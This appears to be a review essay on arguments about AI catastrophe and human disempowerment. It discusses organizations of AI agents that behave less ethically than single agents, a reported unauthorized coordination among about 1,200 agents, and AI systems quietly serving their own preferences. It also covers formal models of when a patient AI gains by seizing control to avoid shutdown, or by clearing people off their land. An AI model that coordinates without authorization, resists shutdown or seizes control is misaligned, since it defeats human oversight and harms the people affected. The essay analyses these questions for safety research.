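To check the language models' ratings, Shen and colleagues paid people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which kind of system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, proposals from single agents averaged 0.72 and those from organizations averaged 0.38. The gap was in the same direction as in the language models' ratings, although the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately and only one person rated each proposal.

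The gap depended heavily on the model. It nearly disappeared in two of the three settings with Opus 4.5, a newer version. The table gives the single agents' advantage in ethics on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Sonnet 4, another Anthropic model, had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's. The researchers found no general gap for the two OpenAI models they tested. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in an organization, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organizations did worse at business than single agents. Good behavior in one agent therefore doesn't guarantee good behavior in a group, though groups don't always behave worse.

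The study can't show whether AI organizations are worse than human ones, because no human consultancy did the tasks. Human organizations committed the kinds of misconduct that inspired the scenarios. Shen and colleagues also chose tasks with a built-in conflict, so their results don't indicate how often a typical AI organization would misbehave. Their agents wrote proposals and programs that nobody put into use, which is weak evidence about whether such an organization would try to gain power.

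AI agents don't always need a manager to coordinate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated without authorization in July 2026. The coordination costs that limit companies' growth may therefore restrain groups of AI agents less.

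### Votes, purchases and the need for labor

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They also presented the argument at a machine learning conference under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes between explicit and implicit control of institutions. People exercise explicit control when they vote or choose what to buy. Implicit control comes from an institution's need for human labor. Even a dictator who wants an army has to keep enough people healthy and willing to fight, and a factory owner has to offer terms that workers will accept. Nobody has to plan implicit control, so people could lose it without noticing.

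The argument is that as AI becomes better and cheaper than people at one job after another, companies that keep their human staff will lose business to those that don't, so even owners who would rather employ people will have to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues put workers' pay at about 60% of American output and consumers' share of spending at about 70%. If wages shrink, people who live on them have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what those people want. People's influence in a market depends on what they own and can sell, and for most people the most valuable thing they can sell is their work.

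Kulveit and colleagues think that governments would also lose interest in their citizens, because states listen to the people they tax and conscript. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes made up more than four fifths of the US federal government's revenue. If most revenue came from AI companies instead, and machines served as soldiers, police and clerks, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

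Some historical evidence supports this. Britain gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918, after conscripting many who didn't have it. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. Countries whose governments depend on oil revenue have also tended to be less democratic. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers, and Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies spend more on them than on any other group, largely because they vote. Explicit control can evidently do a lot by itself, at least in countries where most other people still work.

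Culture might change in a similar way. In the past, a belief that led people to stop working or having children tended to die out along with its believers. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, and kept the economy running, harmful beliefs could spread without that check.

Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Companies that don't need workers can use their money to lobby for laws that speed up automation. People who get their news and advice from AI may be less likely to object, and a government that depends on AI companies for revenue has little reason to slow them down. People also need a lot of land, energy and food to live. If they could no longer influence how society used these resources, they might eventually die out.

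British rule in India shows how implicit control can help people regain power. Indians had little say in how Britain governed them, but the government depended on Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. Independence campaigners exploited this dependence with strikes and boycotts. By 1946, when sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied, Britain could no longer count on its Indian forces. It left the following year, though it also had other reasons to go, including its enormous war debts. Strikes would have threatened the government much less if machines had done the work of its soldiers and clerks.

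A loss of human influence would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that more automation is not enough, and that people must also have lost every realistic way to restore their influence. Someone who lets an AI system manage their savings, for example, has given up some control but can take it back at any time. The paper adds that measuring the loss requires a judgment about which kinds of influence matter.

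### Who would own the machines

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes on the Alignment Forum, accepts much of Kulveit and colleagues' account but disputes their conclusion. If machines do all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and by default the owners will be human. AI systems could invest the money for them. If AI systems earned wages, those wages might be very low, because it would be easy to run more copies to compete for the same jobs. Governments could also tax the wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

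On this view, power would stay in human hands but become concentrated among a few people. The poorer half of American households owns only about 2.5% of the country's household wealth, so if all income went to owners in proportion to their wealth, that half would receive about the same share of income before any redistribution. If a few thousand rich people controlled the future, the rest of humanity would have lost control, though this isn't strictly the outcome in the catastrophe argument.

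*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which defends the more pessimistic view, compares human owners of capital to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned nearly all the capital in their societies. Many kept their land for generations afterward, but most of the new wealth, and eventually political power, went to people who built factories and railways.

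A small difference in growth rates could have the same effect on human owners. Suppose people own 99% of all capital, and it grows by 5% a year after they have paid for what they consume. AI systems control the remaining 1% and consume almost nothing, so their capital grows by 10% a year. The two shares would be equal after about 99 years, or about 34 if the AI systems' capital grew by 20% a year. But this requires AI systems to own capital. If people own everything and have it managed by AI that serves them faithfully, their share stays at 100%. The analogy with the aristocracy has the same weakness, since factory owners were people with legal rights to what they earned.

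*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also asks how the people at the top would lose power. Perhaps dozens of people lead the main AI companies, the United States and China. If developers had solved alignment, these leaders would have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them that competition was about to ruin them all. A group that small should be able to reach an agreement, especially since its members would deal with each other repeatedly and could punish cheaters.

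The disagreement is largely about whether solving alignment would keep people in control. In an interview recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, defended its argument that people would lose control even if every AI system did exactly what it was told. The Alignment Forum notes put the chance of everyone losing power despite solved alignment at roughly a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The notes present this as a guess, but Kulveit and colleagues still need to explain how the richest and best-advised people would lose power.

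In the notes' scenario, about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs all sell AI systems that don't seek power but do serve their own preferences a little when they can. Customers who tolerate this get ahead of those who don't. People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as that an AI system has a right to use some resources as it likes, or that nobody should care what happens in 20 years. They also come to prefer AI systems that don't bring up the problem. Cautious people keep some wealth, but their share of the total shrinks. The author found this story more convincing than expected.

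But the notes also give a reason to doubt that AI systems would remain only slightly misaligned for so long. During that time, people could have millions of superintelligent systems working on alignment. If these systems were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation could help make the next one better aligned. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

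Another objection is that people can deal with a gradual problem when it appears, and will understand it better by then. This is a good reason not to settle every detail now, but it is less reassuring as a general rule. Governments took decades to act on global warming, even though scientists could measure it and people still did the work of government.

### Companies without human customers

Alexander describes a more extreme outcome in *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on Slate Star Codex. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, and the chief executive wants a yacht. The shareholders are saving for retirement, and a parent will use one of the cars to drive a child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone wants something else from it.

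The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each change is profitable. An automated investment fund buys the shares. The batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing, and perhaps spread into space, without benefiting anyone.

Such an economy would need companies that can sustain one another without human customers. Alexander's example is a company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. Suppose a robot mines enough ore for 10 tons of steel before it wears out, and a new robot takes 8 tons to build. Each generation can then have 25% more robots than the last, and after 20 generations there are almost 90 times as many. If a robot took 12 tons to build, the companies would shrink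 without outside money.

Alexander saw good reason to doubt that this would happen. The earliest companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every company should ultimately meet some human demand. A chain of companies owning other companies should likewise end with human shareholders. Nobody has a reason to pay for a loop of companies that serves no one, so it would have to arise by accident.

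Alexander worried about an accidental, gradual drift in purpose from one company to the next. If each company in a chain of 100 served the purposes of the one before it 99% faithfully, only about 37% of the original purpose would be left at the end, compared with about 90% if each were 99.9% faithful. The model is crude because errors can cancel out and customers who get the wrong goods usually complain. Markets already correct long supply chains this way, but this depends on a final customer who knows what they want and can stop paying.

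Even if people kept their shares, Alexander expected automated companies to be hard to control. Companies run by people already look for loopholes in regulations and try to influence their regulators, and an automated company would have no scruples except those its designers managed to program into it. If it were told to maximize shareholder value, it might do so without regard for whether its shareholders survived.

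Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive in a laboratory before anyone could build a whole economy around automated companies. The post describes what might happen if AI instead improved slowly enough for companies to adopt it one job at a time.

### A legal form for companies run by AI

Corporate law still puts people in charge. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be human. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued.

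They propose this because courts need to know whom to hold responsible when an AI agent does harm. Agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, and one job may involve dozens of them from several developers. Under the proposal, an A-corp's action would be legally valid only with a secure digital certificate, which others could check in a public registry. Its AI manager could give other agents limited permissions, for example to spend up to $10,000. Investigators could trace any action to the A-corp and then to its human owners.

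Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence AI systems directly, since owners won't be able to watch everything their agents do. An A-corp would hold the money and computing power its managers needed for their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid fines and to share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that chose those agents badly would waste their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to pursue coherent goals and respond sensibly to legal penalties.

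An ordinary company is partly restrained by the conflicting aims of its managers, staff and owners. A-corps would compete to get rid of such conflicts, which would remove one of the differences between companies and the AI in the catastrophe argument. A coherent organization is easier to deter, but also more dangerous if it finds a way around the law.

Deterrence also works poorly on an organization with little to lose. Suppose an A-corp with $50,000 can earn $40,000 from a project that has a 10% chance of doing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000. But the A-corp would have only $90,000 to lose, so its expected loss is at most $9,000, and the project looks worthwhile. Ordinary companies pose the same problem, and governments often respond by requiring insurance. Under the proposal, the human owners could be liable too, but only if they could reasonably have prevented the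 harm.

Arbel and colleagues consider whether A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment. They answer that the returns from automation will go to someone in any case, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. People could still vote, ban AI from critical sectors, or limit the size of A-corps. A-corps that profited from trade would also have a reason to help stop any AI system that threatened the legal order.

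These powers would be useful, but most are forms of explicit control, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such control will survive once governments stop needing their citizens' work. If they are right, voters would have to set the taxes and limits while governments still depend on their work. The human owners might also give up some control themselves. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner could keep a successful A-corp running well by letting its AI managers spend some of its assets on goals of their own. The managers would then have independent capital, contrary to what is assumed in the optimistic view of human ownership.

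## What survival so far shows about more capable optimizers

Humanity has survived centuries of powerful firms, markets and states, few of which wanted exactly what the people around them wanted. At least three views of misaligned optimizers try to account for this:

- Thesis A: any powerful misaligned optimizer causes an existential catastrophe.
- Thesis B: only an optimizer above the capability threshold does.
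- Thesis C: no optimizer does, as long as it has to live among others who can punish it, compete with it or refuse to work for it.

Grace's outline is closest to thesis A because it requires only that a system be more capable than the most capable human.

### Updating on survival

Bayes' theorem shows how much survival should change someone's mind. The new probability of each thesis is its initial probability multiplied by the chance of survival if that thesis is true, rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

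Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts out thinking theses A, B and C equally likely. If A were true, disaster would probably have struck long ago, so the chance of surviving this long might have been 1%. If B were true, survival would have been likely, though some state might already have crossed the threshold. If C were true, survival would have been slightly more likely than under B.

| Thesis | Before | Chance of survival so far | After |
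|---|---|---|---|
| A: any powerful misaligned optimizer is fatal | 33.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| B: only those above a threshold are | 33.3% | 95% | 48.7% |
| C: none is, if it must live among others | 33.3% | 99% | 50.8% |

Humanity's survival so far nearly rules out thesis A but barely helps us distinguish B from C. Someone who began by thinking B nine times as likely as C would still think it about 8.6 times as likely after taking survival into account.

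A defender of thesis A could argue that the catastrophe takes centuries. If survival so far had a 30% chance under A, the thesis would still have a probability of about 13%. But it would then describe a much slower danger than the one most people who worry about AI have in mind.

The record also counts against versions of thesis B with a low threshold. If the threshold were near the level of a nuclear-armed state, the chance of surviving this long might have been only 50%, and the probability of B would drop back to about a third. Companies are too weak to test this, so the relevant evidence comes from governments.

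### How much risk 81 safe years allow

States have had nuclear weapons for 81 years without causing an existential catastrophe. If the risk each year is *p*, independently of other years, the chance of 81 safe years is

(1 − *p*)^81.

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.6%. The record is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly risk of up to about 3.6%. (A shortcut for this kind of limit is to divide three by the number of years.)

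A risk of 3.6% a year would leave humanity only about a 2.5% chance of surviving another century. Almost everyone thinks the risk is lower, but they must have reasons other than the count of safe years. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 safe years.

Counting from 1600, when the East India Company received its charter, gives 426 years and a limit of about 0.7%. But no organization in 1700 could have killed everyone, so those extra years are poor evidence about organizations that can. AI systems far more capable than any state do not exist yet, so there is no survival record for them.

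### Whether survivors can learn from survival

Some researchers would object even to the case against thesis A, because nobody could have observed humanity's extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of very deadly disasters. They were mainly concerned with natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

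Imagine 1,000 planets with people on them. Each has a 50% chance of a huge eruption, and people have a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. This factor is larger for deadlier disasters. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can't reliably estimate the chance of events that would certainly kill everyone from history.

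If this reasoning applies to powerful optimizers, the table above is wrong. Survivors would observe survival whichever thesis was true, so the probability of each thesis would stay at one third. The corporate version of the argument would be much weaker, because survival would not be evidence against thesis A.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the argument that our survival can't be evidence of safety because we couldn't have observed our own extinction. Suppose Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars, where there are no volcanoes to worry about. Jill could have watched life on Earth end. After many generations in which it didn't, she can reasonably conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about Earth's history that Jill knows. They differ only in who they are, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

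On this view, the shadow argument omits the evidence that survival itself provides. Suppose Jack's people have lived through 11 generations with one eruption, and he is weighing whether the chance of an eruption per generation is 1/2 or 1/11. Given that people survived, a single eruption favors the higher rate by about 4 to 1, because survivors tend to have had unusually few eruptions. But survival itself favors the lower rate by about 281 to 1. Together, the evidence favors the lower rate by about 72 to 1, the same ratio Jack would get from one head in 11 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads was either 1/2 or 1/11.

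Someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should think that heads is very unlikely, though perhaps not impossible. The same reasoning applies to disasters that nobody would survive.

Thomas acknowledges that the argument depends on a disputed view about how to reason from known chances when the outcome affects how many people ever live. But the comparison with Jill is persuasive, so the case against thesis A seems to hold.

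Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, their correction is small for disasters that people would probably survive. If the chance of survival in their example were 90% instead of 10%, the factor of 5.5 would fall to about 1.06. People could still have observed a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity, so the absence of one since 1945 is ordinary evidence about how likely such a war is.

### The argument with a threshold

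Without thesis A, a defender of the catastrophe argument needs something like thesis B. Jenner and Treutlein present a version of it. They argue that people will ask AI to do harder and harder things until some systems can overpower humanity, and that without big advances in alignment, some of those systems will cause an existential catastrophe.

Applying this argument to corporations no longer leads to an obviously false conclusion, because nobody expects them to grow more capable without limit. The argument also covers an AI system that only gives advice, since Jenner and Treutlein count it and the people who carry out its plans as a single goal-directed system.

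The argument now depends on facts about AI that we can't learn from the history of institutions, such as where the threshold for danger lies. Jenner and Treutlein think it is easier to take over the world than to make sure no AI system ever will, so systems too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to make the world permanently safe. They admit that their view of how dangerous that task would be is based on intuition, not calculation.

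A commenter pointed out that permanent safety isn't necessary if the risk falls quickly enough. If the risk is 1% this year and falls by a twentieth every year after that, humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely, although no year is ever perfectly safe. One of the post's authors agreed that this was a weakness in it.

Grace had made a related complaint about the forces that are supposed to make AI more goal-directed. These forces have finite strength, and disaster requires a particular amount of goal-directedness. An argument that estimates neither can't show whether or when disaster will follow. An argument that relies on a threshold nobody has located has the same problem.

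The argument also depends on AI improving faster than people learn to control it. Developers normally find out what is wrong with a system by using it, then fix the next one. Jenner and Treutlein expect this process to stop working before AI systems are good enough to take over alignment work, but they say a reasonable person could disagree.

Speed also affects which goals are dangerous. Grace suggested that systems with short-term goals might be fairly safe, since someone trying to win a timed chess game has no reason to spend the game getting rich. Jenner and Treutlein answer that if a system could take over the world within a year, doing so could be useful for any goal a few years away.

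Finally, either one system has to cross the threshold alone, or several have to work together without other AI systems stopping them. The unauthorized coordination between agents in July 2026 is evidence that AI systems sometimes cooperate in ways nobody asked for, but it is much weaker evidence that they would keep cooperating in a struggle for control of the world, where each might do better by betraying the rest.

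### When sparing people would pay

The best case for thesis C comes from *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026), which describes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the superintelligence will buy the zinc.

Thompson then considers what happens as people's protections are removed one at a time. If the superintelligence is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to a rival's territory, so the superintelligence has a reason to take only some of their zinc. If there are no rivals, it still has a reason to leave people enough to keep them producing. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a secure dictator may tax people instead of robbing them.

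Let *S* be what the superintelligence gets in the first year by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later year from people who have stopped producing much, and *T* what it gets every year by taxing them. It values next year's income at a fraction *δ* of this year's. Taxing is better if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose taking everything people have yields 100 units this year and 10 a year afterward, while taxing them yields 40 every year. The superintelligence will tax people if its discount factor *δ* is at least two thirds. Thompson expects it to be patient, because software can have backups and no natural lifespan. On this account, giving AI systems only short-term goals could backfire by removing their reason to leave anything for later.

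In Thompson's bleakest case, a superintelligence gets only one chance to rob people. They respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. A patient superintelligence that wants more zinc then has to pay in advance. Thompson based this on a study of how people in west central Africa dealt with bandits before colonial rule.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if punishment, escape and patience all fail. That makes the outcome sound less likely than it may be, because a system strong enough to ignore punishment might also be strong enough to prevent escape. The model is also weaker evidence against loss of control than against extinction, since a humanity that paid taxes forever to a ruler it could never remove would still have lost control of its future.

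The argument also assumes that a superintelligence would gain more from people than from using their land and energy for something else. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. A superintelligence might be better than people at producing zinc and still prefer to spend its time designing spacecraft.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky answers that comparative advantage assumes both sides continue to exist. It doesn't guarantee that people will produce more from a given amount of sunlight than a superintelligence would. Horses could still pull things after cars arrived, but feeding them wasn't always profitable. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* also quotes his example of Native Americans, whose labor was not necessarily worth more to Europeans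 than their land.

This can reverse the effect of patience. Suppose a town pays a superintelligence $10 million a year, machines on the same land would earn it $30 million a year, and clearing the town would cost $100 million. A superintelligence that values next year's income at more than about 83% of this year's would profit from clearing the town, while a less patient one would leave it alone.

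Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, finds that patience is dangerous for another reason. In this model, an AI system earns a reward *r* at every step until people shut it down, which they do with probability *p* per step. It can instead pay a cost *C* to seize control, after which it is safe forever. With *γ* as its patience, it gains by seizing control if

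*γr*/(1 − *γ*) − *C* > *r*/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

If the discount factor *γ* is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, seizing control is worth up to about 49 steps of reward. If *γ* is 0.9, it isn't worthwhile even if it carries no penalty. Saklakov also argues that peace is unstable unless the system would be worse off fighting, because people who know it has nothing to lose will try to shut it down first.

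The model assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds. If failure meant shutdown, the patient system would need at least a 51% chance of success to justify an attempt, even one with no other downside, so effective defenses could still deter it.

Thompson and Saklakov disagree less than it seems, since Saklakov asks whether a system would seize control and Thompson mostly asks how it would treat people it already has power over. A patient system might take over early to protect its future, then treat people well enough to keep them productive.

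### Whether people keep their leverage

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) surveys several versions of the hope that AI and people will go on needing each other. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better, because the supply of AI would be limited. He makes an exception for a world where energy can be turned into more computing, since starving people might then be profitable. The economist Robin Hanson puts more trust in a legal system that AI also accepts, under which people could live on what they own.

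Mohseni argues that bargaining guarantees people only what they would get if the bargaining failed. A powerful AI system could make that outcome much worse than life before the system existed, so people could reach a bargain and still end up worse off than they were before AI.

In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in people's hands, so people need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before. An AI system that doesn't care about people can hand over a fifth and keep 80% at full productivity, or keep everything and work without human help. If it would be less than 80% as productive without help, a deal can leave both sides better off. This assumes that a fifth is also enough to support the people whose work the AI needs. If it would be more than 80% as productive without help, human help is worth less to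 it than a fifth of the resources.

People might still be able to threaten a fully independent system. In the same example, it would agree to hand over a fifth only if people could otherwise destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. Sabotage that destroys 30 units is a serious threat to a system that can produce 100, but not to one that can produce 1,000.

Mohseni concludes that once people have lost both kinds of leverage, they need AI that cares about them. Even then, AI systems that keep more for themselves may spread at the expense of the others unless something reliably punishes them.

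Mohseni's model assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, so it doesn't prove that people will lose their leverage. Mohseni acknowledges that this might not happen if new work for people keeps appearing. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites for the opposing view, argues that an AI system that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. That is true of deliberate harm, but the system could still harm people by taking the land and energy they use. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient superintelligence to pollute less, though it is unclear what they could pay it with.

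The record of firms and states fits thesis C well, but it also fits the view that people were safe only because institutions needed them, so it can't settle the question.

### Institutions and the pace of change

AI might also remain dependent on people for a long time because society changes slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace limited mainly by how fast people and organizations can change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to remove such delays where they can, while still providing stability.

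Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues still take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

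Slow change would support thesis C by giving people time to strengthen their defenses while AI still needs humans. The paper also calls for many other kinds of protection, including alignment, and argues that society's ability to withstand and recover from harm has received too little attention.

Institutions mostly slow down those who need their cooperation, which weakens this case. A drug company can't sell a medicine until a regulator approves it, but an AI system that broke into a data center to run copies of itself wouldn't wait for anyone's approval.
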